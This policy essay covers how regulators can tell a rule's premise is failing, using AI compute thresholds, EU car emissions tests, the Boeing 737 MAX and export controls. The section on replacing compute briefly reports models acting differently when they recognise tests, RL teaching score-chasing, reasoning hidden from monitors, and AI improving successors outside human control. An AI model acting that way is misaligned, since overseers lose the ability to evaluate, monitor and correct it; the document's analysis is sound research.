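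His figure and Anthropic's can both be right. McCandlish's statement covered only most of the year's Claude models, so the largest may have used more than 10^26. Other companies may also train less efficiently, as Anthropic believes. Anthropic expects a 10^25 threshold to affect it more than it affects most developers. But if some frontier models use 10^27 and others less than 10^26, models of similar ability differ more than tenfold in compute. This weakens Sacks's comparison, because he treats compute as a guide to how advanced a model is.

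His worry about startups is better founded, and the growing number of models above 10^25 strengthens it. It applies most directly to the EU, which uses that threshold with no revenue test. Anthropic's proposal targets large developers, so it would not cover startups if "large" means what it does in SB 53.

### Numbers that only developers know

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret from competitors, and McCandlish accepted that publishing even a rough upper limit had a downside. Outsiders have to estimate it from a model's price, its speed and the chips the company can buy, and their estimates can be far off. One regular estimator, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he revised several of his assumptions in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread.

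One reason for the error is that operations vary in precision. Chips can calculate with 16-bit or less precise 8-bit numbers, and Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips run 8-bit operations 4.4 times as fast. The same chips running for a month could therefore perform more than four times as many operations in one format as in the other. Heim and Koessler pointed out in 2024 that there was no standard way to measure training compute. They thought the details unimportant because the largest training runs were growing fourfold each year, but the details matter if a developer's models are close to a legal threshold.

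It is also unclear where a training run begins and ends. Developers often train a small model on text written by a larger one, which is called distillation, and the small model gains ability that depends on the compute used to train the larger one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason. The AI Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate such data. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that its figure includes RL, but it remains unclear whether the figure includes compute used by larger models.

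A cloud provider can check its customers' totals, as Heim and Koessler hoped, but when a company trains on its own chips, as Google does, regulators have no supplier to ask. A developer that stays under the threshold also has nothing to declare. Regulators therefore learn about the models that a threshold catches but hear little about the ones it misses, which are the evidence that it no longer works. The FCC could count television stations itself, but here the evidence belonged to a company that the rule was written to cover, and the public has it because the company chose to publish it.

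Forecasters have the same difficulty. Epoch AI's records for 2023 list 70 notable models but include a training compute figure for only 44. Epoch AI also projects that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. That date is near, and nobody outside the companies can check the projection.

### What could replace or supplement compute

The simplest change is to combine compute with another measure. SB 53 already adds revenue, which is easy to audit and keeps the heaviest duties away from small firms. But those duties apply only to developers above both thresholds, so the revenue test cannot extend them to a strong model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the law's compute threshold. Revenue would help with such models only if lawmakers used it to justify a lower compute threshold, as Anthropic proposes, or let either test trigger the duties. Both approaches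 would still miss a startup with billions of dollars of investment and no sales.

Kumar and Manning's moving threshold also fails here. If the largest training run used about 10^27 FLOP, as Sacks's figure suggests, a threshold one-tenth as high would be 10^26 FLOP, and most of the 2026 Claude models fell below that.

Testing what a model can do avoids using compute as a proxy. Heim and Koessler recommend using such tests alongside compute, not in place of it, because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. A regulator also needs a simple way to decide whom to test. The tests have weaknesses too, and Ho and colleagues note that developers' models outgrow most of them within months or years. AISI's results mean that a test with a small token budget can make a dangerous model look safe, and that the error is larger for newer models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI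 systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, prefers pretraining loss. In November 2026 he proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. His proposal was voluntary, but a legislature could use the same measure. Loss is a single number that does not top out as tests do, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It also remains informative, since Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, read OpenAI's figures as proof that pretraining is still improving. Unlike compute,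 loss falls when algorithms get better, so it would have reflected much of the progress that the 10^26 threshold missed.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The table of OpenAI models shows the most obvious one, which is that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes him as saying that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

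His next objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how they finish pretraining, add a second training goal, or measure loss on text that differs in format from the training data. None of these changes has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss. Making a model look worse on a broad capability test is harder, because the developer must either sell a worse product or lie. Companies also measure loss on their own data in their own units, so a shared limit would first require a standard test.

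Finally, Kaplan argues that a cap on pretraining would push companies to train smaller models harder with RL, which may be more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its developers want. As evidence, he cites Anthropic's automated audits for misbehaviour in four recent Claude models. The smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67, where lower is better, and the other two fell in order between them. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Four models from one company are too few to settle whether larger models or heavier RL pose the greater risk. The largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which could explain its lower score. OpenAI has also found that models with lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors cannot read it.

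The last candidate is the share of AI research that AI performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its compute. Kaplan and Pachocki worry most about AI systems improving their successors without human control, and this share would give warning of that. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, thinks this share and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

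The share of research done by AI measures how a company works, so it would miss a model that is dangerous for other reasons, such as one that helps a novice make a pathogen. It would also be harder for outsiders to check than compute. METR tried to check it for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with extensive access to Anthropic's internal information. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, even by people who had seen it. Anthropic now plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

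## Signals that a premise is failing

Anthropic knew before any regulator that many frontier models fell below California's compute threshold, because it had the figures. To find such failures themselves, regulators have to record something that changes when a premise fails. They can track the gap between a proxy and what it stands for, activity that moves to where a rule is weak, products that only just meet a limit, requests for exemptions, the results of enforcement, and recommendations that officials keep repeating. Any of these can serve as a signpost if the regulator decides in advance what value will count as failure.

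### A widening gap: the European fuel test

In 2009 the European Union set binding limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. Officials judged compliance by a laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle, in which a car runs on rollers. The limits were based on the assumption that a car that emits less in the laboratory emits correspondingly less on the road.

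Official emissions figures for cars roughly matched road emissions at first. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, combined 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Road emissions exceeded official figures by about 8% for cars from 2001 and by 39% for cars from 2017. One source, a Swiss motoring association that tests about 20 popular models a year, found no gap in 1996.

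The figures depend on whose cars are in the sample. An earlier edition, ICCT (2016), put the gap at 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) gives the latest estimate, 4% in 2001 and a peak of about 37% in 2016. Company cars have larger gaps than private ones because their drivers have less reason to save fuel and spend more time on motorways. A regulator with only one source could therefore misjudge the gap by several percentage points, but the gap grew in all 15 sources.

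Suppose the EU had adopted a rule in 2001 to start an inquiry if the gap between official and road emissions exceeded 15% of the official figure two years in a row. Requiring a second year guards against one odd sample. Tietge and colleagues give the EU's official average for every year and estimate road emissions from fuel records that German drivers log on Spritmonitor.de. For 2009, the gap is (172 − 146) / 146, or 18%.

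| Year | Official average (g/km) | Estimated road average (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

The 2009 figures, from the year the binding limits were adopted, would have triggered the alarm. The ICCT published its first warning in 2012, and the EU began replacing the test in September 2017.

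A good alarm level is easy to choose after seeing the whole series, so other levels are worth trying. A 10% alarm fires in 2006 and a 20% alarm in 2011. The 2026 estimate of the 2001 gap is three points smaller than the one used here. If every gap were that much smaller, the 15% alarm would also fire in 2011. Each of these dates is at least six years before the new test.

The limits probably helped widen the gap, which grew by about one percentage point a year from 2001 to 2007 and by about three a year from 2007 to 2015. Manufacturers now had a strong reason to get low results, and could do so in several ways under the test. They supplied the figures for air and rolling resistance that the laboratory used to set the rollers, but independent organisations measured higher resistance. One study attributed more than a third of the gap to these figures, and another attributed more than half to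 tolerances in the laboratory procedure. The gap also jumped when manufacturers redesigned a model.

The gap stopped growing after 2015, although the old test had not changed. Tietge and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may have fully exploited the test's tolerances, faced little pressure between targets, and sold fewer diesels, which tend to have larger gaps. A regulator who tracked only growth would have become less concerned even though the gap was still close to 40%.

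In 2015 the ICCT correctly predicted that the new test would roughly halve the gap, and warned that the test might contain new loopholes. Since 2021 new cars have carried on-board meters that record fuel use and distance. Díaz and colleagues used these to put the gap for petrol and diesel cars at 18% for 2021 and 19% for 2023. The gap for plug-in hybrids was many times larger.

### Plug-in hybrids: an assumption inside a formula

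A plug-in hybrid can run on a battery that its owner charges from the mains, or on petrol or diesel. A laboratory can measure emissions in each mode but not how far owners drive in each. The EU therefore assumes a share of electric driving, called the utility factor, and calculates:

official CO2 = U × battery-mode emissions + (1 − U) × engine-mode emissions

where U is the utility factor. The blogger LeRaffl (2026), in *Good on Paper*, gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing on its battery and 160 g/km on petrol. If U is 75%, its official figure is 40 g/km. If U is 25%, the figure for the same car is 120 g/km.

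Particle.news' *Plug-In Hybrids Emit Nearly Five Times Official Levels, Major EU Study Finds* cites the campaign group Transport & Environment, which found that plug-in hybrids drove about 27% of their distance on electricity, while the official calculation assumed about 84%. Their engines therefore ran for 73% of the distance instead of 16%, so by the formula they should emit about 4.6 times the official figure. The group measured 4.9 times for cars registered in 2023, so the error in the assumed electric share, or utility factor, explains most of the gap. Some of the rest occurs because the engine sometimes starts during supposedly electric driving.

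The EU had a built-in way to detect this failure. According to the European Environment Agency, EU law requires the European Commission to monitor the meters so that test values stay representative. *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) gave the first results, for cars registered in 2021. Plug-in hybrids emitted 139 g/km on the road, 3.5 times their official 40 g/km and only 23% less than ordinary petrol and diesel cars. The Commission concluded that the test's assumptions "do not hold in real-world conditions".

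That sample was uneven, since Mercedes made 39% of the plug-in hybrids in it. Díaz and colleagues had meter data for about 8 million cars of all kinds, including 54% of the plug-in hybrids registered in 2021. Those hybrids emitted 265% more on the road than the official figure, and plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted 401% more. The 2023 sample covered only 16% of plug-in hybrids and may have included too many expensive models, whose makers can collect the data remotely.

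An accurate ratio of road to official emissions can still mislead. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports Transport & Environment's finding that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted 138 g/km on the road against an official 28, while those registered in 2024 emitted 145 against 24. The ratio rose from about five to six, but road emissions rose by only 5%. If the official figure had stayed at 28, the ratio would have been 5.2, so most of the increase came from more generous ratings. A regulator should also record the gap in grams, which grew from 110 to 121.

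Transport & Environment (2022) had asked for utility factors to reflect real driving by 2025 and to be updated regularly after that. In 2023 the Commission adopted a correction in two steps, for 2025 and 2027. It accepted the need for a correction quickly, about two years after the meters became compulsory and before it published its own first results.

The second step was due to start on 29 November 2026, but Potter, in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*, reports that the Commission proposed a day earlier to keep the 2025 factors until January 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km. According to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026), the Commission wants to give manufacturers time to invest and a reason to build cars with longer ranges. National governments or the European Parliament may still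 object, and LeRaffl expects a committee of member states to vote on 8 December.

Longer ranges will cut emissions only if owners charge their cars, and a main reason for the gap between real and official emissions is that owners charge less than the formula assumes. electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) estimates the effect of this error. About 840,000 new plug-in hybrids are registered each year, each is expected to cover 240,000 km, and the gap averages 99 g/km, so the official figures omit about 20 million tonnes of CO2 over the lifetime of each year's cars.

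### Activity moving to where a rule is generous

A manufacturer whose new cars exceed its CO2 limit on average pays €95 for each g/km of excess on every car it registers. If it is already over the limit, selling LeRaffl's example car rated at 40 g/km instead of 120 saves it 80 × €95, or €7,600. Transport & Environment's *Closing the growing PHEV loophole* (2025) argues that manufacturers used plug-in hybrids as "compliance vehicles" for this reason.

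A regulator can catch this by recording what share of activity falls in the category the rule treats most leniently. Volvo's petrol and diesel cars had a gap of about 16% in 2021–2023, below the industry average, so a check on those cars alone would have raised no concern. But plug-in hybrids made up 35% of Volvo's registrations in 2023. With them included, its gap was 163%, the largest of any major make.

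Activity can also move for reasons unrelated to the rule. Some buyers, for example, choose a plug-in hybrid because it can use a battery in town and petrol on long trips. To tell whether the rule caused a shift, a regulator can compare sales with those in a country without the rule, or look for a sudden change when the rule begins. It also needs data from outside its remit. A regulator that counted only broadcasts would have missed British political adverts moving online.

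### Products just inside a limit

The distribution of car ranges around the Commission's proposed 80 km threshold would be another signal. If 30 new models had ranges of 70 to 79 km and 32 had ranges of 80 to 89 km, the threshold would seem to have little effect on design. If there were 4 models in the lower band and 58 in the upper, manufacturers would probably be designing cars to qualify. A regulator should count the products in narrow bands on each side of a limit every year, because a cluster that forms after the rule starts is better evidence of this than one that was already there.

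A cluster of products just inside a limit shows that the limit affects design, which may be what the regulator wants. The Commission would regard more cars with an 80 km range as a success. The premise is in doubt only if the products just inside the limit cause the harm that the limit was meant to prevent. For plug-in hybrids, that would mean cars with ranges just over 80 km still ran mostly on petrol.

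Products can also fall outside a regulatory threshold without clustering near it. Better algorithms allowed some frontier AI models to be trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and there is no evidence that their developers were aiming for that number.

### Requests for exemptions

Firms are often the first to run into a rule's outdated assumptions, when a new product doesn't fit the rule's wording. A regulator should record who asks for an exemption or interpretation, which provision causes the difficulty, which feature of the product doesn't fit, and how long the answer takes. Between 2002 and 2013, the Federal Election Commission received too few requests about digital disclaimers for them to stand out in any annual report, but nearly all of them concerned formats with little room for text.

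Requests may increase only because an industry has grown or a definition is unclear. They may also fall because firms have learned that the regulator cannot agree on an answer. A firm may also ask for relief from a rule whose premise is sound. For example, The Next Web reports that carmakers want the 2027 correction to the utility factor cancelled, which would keep a less accurate assumption in use.

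### Enforcement that finds nothing

If inspectors stop finding breaches, everyone may be obeying the rule, or inspectors may be checking something that no longer matters. A regulator cannot tell which from the number of breaches alone, so it also needs to record how many checks it made and to measure separately the harm that the rule is meant to prevent.

European carmakers met their 2015 CO2 target of 130 g/km two years early. In 2013 the official average was 127 g/km, but the estimated average on the road was 166 g/km. Between 2001 and 2017 official emissions fell by 30% and road emissions by about 10%, so about two-thirds of the reported reduction did not occur on the road.

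The separate measure can mislead too. If people had started driving faster, road emissions could have risen even with a perfect test. Earlier ICCT studies considered changes in driving and found they did not explain the growing gap. The regulator has to make the same check before blaming the rule. Some harms are also so rare or slow that they don't appear in the figures for years.

### Repeated warnings and the Boeing 737 MAX

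Sometimes officials have already identified a failing premise and recommended a change that nobody made. It helps to record how often a body has repeated a recommendation and what reason the recipient gave for not acting. Repetition alone proves little, because agencies routinely ask for more powers. A repeated recommendation deserves more attention if the recipient has never addressed the facts behind it.

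American aviation officials had written about one such assumption for more than two decades before it contributed to two crashes. The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. A faulty sensor could activate MCAS by mistake.

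MCAS moved the stabiliser, a surface on the aircraft's tail. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted movement, counteract it immediately and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting electrical power to the stabiliser's motor. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and this classification determined the safety requirements.

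Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the stabiliser. A faulty sensor also sets off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and it triggers alerts that the speed and altitude readings differ between the two sides of the cockpit.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which was assisting the foreign investigations, compared the crews' actions with the assumption. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the stabiliser on the Lion Air flight pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they did not fully correct.

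The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, with a different crew. That crew countered several movements of the stabiliser before the captain cut the power to its motor. He restored the power, saw the problem return and cut it again. The crew landed safely, but they had not reacted as Boeing assumed either.

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an expanded runaway stabiliser procedure that described the symptoms and told pilots to leave the electric trim off. The procedure still relied on pilots to identify the fault among several alerts. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and appear to have used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down. The flight data suggest that the electric trim was on again about 32 seconds before impact.

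The NTSB made seven recommendations. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reconsider its assessments in light of every alert that pilots might face, to require the same for other large aircraft, and to tell foreign regulators. It also asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules. The last two recommendations were for cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action. HeraldNet reported a further suggestion that tests include ordinary airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots.

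The problem was already familiar. In 1996 an FAA team found that the variety of alerts in some aircraft could make it hard for pilots to identify the main failure. In 2002 researchers from the FAA and industry found no method for estimating how likely a particular design was to cause human error, and concluded that the processes for checking pilots' responses needed improvement. The FAA's guidance on safety assessments dated from 1988.

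The assumption about pilots' responses was partly stale and partly untested. It was probably more reasonable when aircraft systems were more separate. The NTSB explains that in highly integrated aircraft, one fault can set off an alert in every connected system. But if nobody had a good way to measure pilots' responses in 2002, the FAA could not have known how well the assumption held before then. There was no yearly gap to plot, as there was for the fuel test. When a failure is rare and deadly, regulators have to test the premise deliberately, under realistic conditions, before an accident happens.

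### How many alarms are real?

Suppose 10 of a regulator's 100 rules are stale, and a signal catches 80% of stale rules but wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. It would flag 8 stale rules and 18 sound ones, so only 8 of its 26 flags, or 31%, would be correct.

Suppose 10 of a regulator's 100 rules are stale, and 8 of those raise an alarm, as do 18 sound rules. Repealing every rule that raised an alarm would scrap the 18 sound rules along with the 8 stale ones. Investigating those 26 rules instead would give the regulator the chance to correct the 8 stale ones without examining all 100. It would still miss two stale rules, so a rule that raises no alarm is probably sound, but not certainly.

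The result depends heavily on how many rules are stale to begin with, which nobody knows.

| Stale rules out of 100 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 19.6 | 8% |
| 10 | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| 30 | 24 | 14 | 63% |

A second signal helps if it is independent of the first. An equally accurate second signal, applied to the 26 flagged rules, will on average flag 6.4 of the stale ones and 3.6 of the sound ones, so 64% of the remaining alarms are real. Two analyses of the same data are not independent. The ICCT and Transport & Environment both used the on-board meters, so an error in the meters would affect both analyses. The driver logs on Spritmonitor.de are a better check on the meters for petrol and diesel cars, because they come from a different source.

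An inquiry can be small. For the fuel test, the EU could have asked independent laboratories to measure the resistance of cars already on sale and compare the results with the manufacturers' figures. Researchers had published such a comparison by 2011.

### Who raises the alarm

Regulated firms usually know most about how a rule works in practice, but they also gain from calling a costly rule outdated. Suppose 10 of 100 rules are stale, and firms complain about 80% of the stale rules and half of the sound ones. They would complain about 53 rules, of which only 8, or 15%, would be stale. Regulators should still listen, but they should ask for the data behind each complaint.

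Firms also have reason to keep quiet about a stale premise that saves them money. The old fuel test made cars look more efficient than they were, and Tietge and colleagues note that it penalised manufacturers who reported realistic figures, because their competitors could meet the same targets more cheaply. Boeing knew far more about MCAS than the FAA did, and the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX has a section called "A Plan to Downplay MCAS". A warning is more credible when it goes against the interests of whoever gives it, as when Anthropic asked for a lower compute threshold that it expected to affect its own models.

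Outsiders often have worse data. For years the ICCT had to rely on drivers' fuel logs and similar sources, and ACEA, the European carmakers' association, objected that these were not "fully representative". e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* quotes ACEA as saying the on-board meters were the only official EU source and had not been running long enough to show a trend. The objection had some merit, since drivers who log their fuel are mostly private owners. But the meters later showed a gap 5 to 7 percentage points larger than the logs did, so the logs had made the carmakers look better than they were.

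Outsiders have interests too. Transport & Environment campaigns against weakening the rules on plug-in hybrids, and the European Climate Foundation paid for the ICCT's 2026 study. Anyone can check their work against the meter data, which the European Environment Agency publishes.

An independent investigator may be better placed than firms or campaigners to detect a failing premise. The NTSB had access to Boeing's safety analysis and no commercial interest in the result. As it told the Senate, it neither sets operating standards nor certifies aircraft, so it had no earlier approval of the 737 MAX to defend. This also meant it could only make recommendations to the FAA, which had approved the aircraft.

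## Horizon scanning and written-down assumptions

Every signal described so far helps test an assumption that somebody has already noticed. Officials who have never noticed that New York's steering rule assumes a human driver have no reason to collect figures on driverless cars. They can use two methods to work out what to collect. Horizon scanning is a systematic search outside the rule for early signs of developments that may matter later. Assumption checking starts with the rule itself and involves listing what its drafters took for granted.

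Horizon scanning can reveal changes in technology, and written-down assumptions help show which rules those changes affect. A scanner reading transport news could have learned that engineers were building self-steering cars without ever thinking of section 1226. A word-by-word review of section 1226 could have recorded the assumption that "a person is steering", but the reviewer might not have known how soon that would stop being true.

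### How a scan works

Health services run some of the most regular scans, because they have to decide whether to pay for new drugs and devices. Spain's RedETS programme looks for emerging health technologies other than drugs. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) describes its three steps. Staff first search PubMed, a database of medical research, along with the biomedical press and other sources. A working group and clinicians then screen the results, and a tool called PriTec helps them rank what remains. *The Early Awareness and Alert System in Sweden* describes two later steps, in which staff assess or predict each technology's impact and pass the information on.

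An election regulator could copy this process. Suppose that in 2021 its staff had collected reports of programs that generate pictures from written descriptions. They would have dropped reports of programs that could not affect campaigns within, say, five years, and ranked the rest by likely effect and by how soon it might arrive. For the top few, they would have written a short briefing on what the technology does, which rules it touches and what nobody yet knows. They would then have given the briefing to an official who can propose a change in the law, with a deadline for that official to reply.

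In a hospital system, such a briefing goes to whoever must decide whether to buy the product. Most regulators have no equivalent decision to make. A regulator with 100 rules and briefings on 15 topics a year would have 1,500 pairs of rule and topic to consider. Unless someone has already written down what each rule assumes, the only way to find the pairs that matter is to reread the rules.

### How accurate are scans?

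The best long-run evidence comes from conservation. In 2009 a group of 23 scientists and practitioners picked 15 little-known issues that might greatly affect biodiversity, and published them in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, 2010). In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) followed each issue through the scientific literature and the news.

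| What happened to the issue | Number of issues |
|---|---|
| Widespread effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

Eleven of the 15 issues had at least moderate effects. The five with widespread effects include microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, which few people outside the field were discussing in 2009. The reviewers also found that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the issues and more involved in them. They could not tell how much of this was due to the scan, because microplastics would probably have attracted attention anyway.

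The score has other limits. Eight of the nine reviewers had taken part in the original scan, so they were largely judging their own work. They also had no comparison group, such as 15 issues chosen quickly by one well-read ecologist. Most importantly, they reviewed only the issues on the list, so they could not count the important developments that the scan had missed. Regulators need that count because missed developments leave stale assumptions in place.

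Health scanners are better placed to measure misses, because health agencies keep records of the technologies they later assessed. Puñal-Riobóo and colleagues set out to judge the accuracy of RedETS by collecting its files on emerging technologies from 2016 to 2023 and reviewing full assessment reports. Comparing the two sets of records can show which technologies reached a full assessment without being flagged by the scan. But this comparison assumes that any technology an agency chose to assess was important.

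*Looking at the fringes of MedTech innovation*, a review of scanning methods for medical technology, calls scanning "a reliable method to inform legal, regulatory or procurement decisions". That is a strong claim, since *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* reports that there is still no standard guidance on how to report the way scanners identify, select and rank technologies. Without such guidance, scans with different results are hard to compare. Few countries had a horizon scanning system for medicines when Vogler (2022) surveyed officials in 44 countries in and near Europe in 2019 for *Ready for the future?*. Only six did, including Iceland, Italy and the Netherlands.

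### From a scan to a changed rule

In 2003 the Electoral Commission asked for imprints on online material. This was, in effect, a successful horizon scan, but ministers took fifteen years to accept the point. An accurate scan helps people notice a problem sooner but cannot make anyone act on it.

The UK later created the Regulatory Horizons Council to bring such warnings closer to ministers. The independent committee, announced in 2019, advised on how regulation should adapt to new technologies. Its clearest success was on nuclear fusion. British licensing law for nuclear sites dates from 1965 and was designed around fission reactors, which carry a risk of runaway reactions that fusion plants do not. In 2021 the council recommended leaving fusion with the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive, outside the nuclear licensing regime. Parliament followed this advice in the Energy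 Act 2023, before anyone had built a commercial fusion plant.

The premise was corrected about two years after the advice, before it could cause harm. But ministers were already paying for the design of a prototype fusion plant and wanted investors to have clear rules, so the council was advising them to do something they already favoured. The Electoral Commission did not have this advantage with imprints.

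In October 2024 the government set up the Regulatory Innovation Office, which took over the council's work. The office exists to help new products reach the market faster, so it mostly hears about rules that hold companies back. It is less likely to hear about rules that have become too weak, because those don't frustrate applicants.

AI has its own horizon scans. The International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in January 2025, reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what might go wrong. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, describes how fast models are improving at tasks such as hacking. It is hard to name a rule that changed because of either report. The international report deliberately makes no policy recommendations, which helped governments with very different policies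 to support it. That choice also means it doesn't list the rules whose assumptions the evidence contradicts.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added to the AI Act's list of banned practices in response to harm already under way. It bans AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. Its preamble cites technological and social developments since the Act, including the "widespread use" of such systems. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. A horizon scanner who read about early "nudification" apps could have proposed it before the original Act passed in 2024.

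### Assumption-based planning

The other method, assumption-based planning, comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. According to RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, its researchers developed the method mainly for the US Army, which has to plan decades ahead. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) explains that an organisation's unwelcome surprises often come from assumptions that its leaders did not expect to fail or had "forgotten" they were making.

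Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* sets out five steps that start from a finished plan. Planners first list the plan's assumptions. They then identify those that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan would need major changes without them, and vulnerable, meaning a plausible event could break them. For each of these, they choose signposts that would show it failing, shaping actions that help keep it true, and hedging actions that prepare the organisation in case it fails.

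The EU's assumption that plug-in hybrids run mostly on electricity shows how this would work for a rule. It is load-bearing because the official emissions figure depends on it, and vulnerable because owners can choose not to plug the car in. A signpost might be a measured electric share below 70% in two successive years. A shaping action would be to require employers to pay for charging at company-car drivers' homes, so that electricity costs those drivers no more than petrol. A hedging action would be to draft a replacement formula in advance, ready to adopt when the signpost is reached. The measured share was about 27%, so far below 70% that officials who had planned this way in time would not have had to argue about the exact threshold.

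The same exercise helps to separate assumptions that matter from those that don't. Section 1226 is also based on the assumption that a car has some kind of steering mechanism. This assumption doesn't matter, because the law would have nothing to apply to in a car without one.

Dewar (2009), in *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, describes a fairly narrow role for assumption-based planning (ABP), which is to test and improve existing plans. That suits regulation, since a statute in force is a finished plan. His support for the method comes from RAND's experience with a variety of planners, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of organisations that did and did not use it. The method is also difficult to apply because people are bad at listing assumptions they do not know they hold; in 1971, for example, a legislator might have thought it silly to write that drivers are human.

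Regulators can reduce the problem by going through the text and asking what each noun and verb presupposes. "Person" and "operates" in section 1226 presuppose somebody at the wheel, and "printer" in the British imprint rules presupposes paper. Regulators can also treat the results of a scan as a list of plausible events and ask which assumptions would survive each one. Dewar's second step needs such a list, so a regulator that already scans has done part of that step.

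### Supercomputers and the limit that kept moving

In the 1990s, American officials tried something close to this with a limit on computing power. The United States required licences to export powerful computers to some countries, because a foreign military might use them to design weapons. Officials set the limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

The limit went out of date quickly. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which was not a statement of the main panel's views, warned that progress in mainstream and high-performance computing had made fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete. In September 1993 the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, President Clinton also decided that year to have the controls reassessed periodically.

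*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a reassessment carried out at Stanford University, set out a framework for testing the basic premises of export controls on high-performance computers, then used it to look for limits that could work. The follow-up study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, lists those premises. The first is that without a high-performance computer, people can solve some problems important to national security only badly or not at all. The second is that some countries of concern to the United States have the scientists and the armed forces to pursue such problems. The third is that high-performance computers have features that allow effective control.

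Each premise can fail separately. If weapons designers can do their work on an ordinary workstation, denying them a supercomputer achieves nothing. If no hostile country has the expertise to use one, the licences don't improve security. If buyers can get the same machine elsewhere, or build it from parts, the controls only cost American manufacturers sales.

Together the premises limit where the threshold can sit. Computers that nobody can control set the lowest sensible value, and the computing needs of important military problems set the highest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that buyers everywhere can get machines of up to 5,000 MTOPS, and that three military problems need at least 8,000, 15,000 and 40,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 8,000 keeps all three out of reach. If machines of 10,000 MTOPS become freely available, the regulator has to raise the threshold to at least 10,000,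 and the first problem is permanently within reach. Once machines of 40,000 are freely available, no threshold can keep any of the three out of reach, and the rule no longer serves its purpose.

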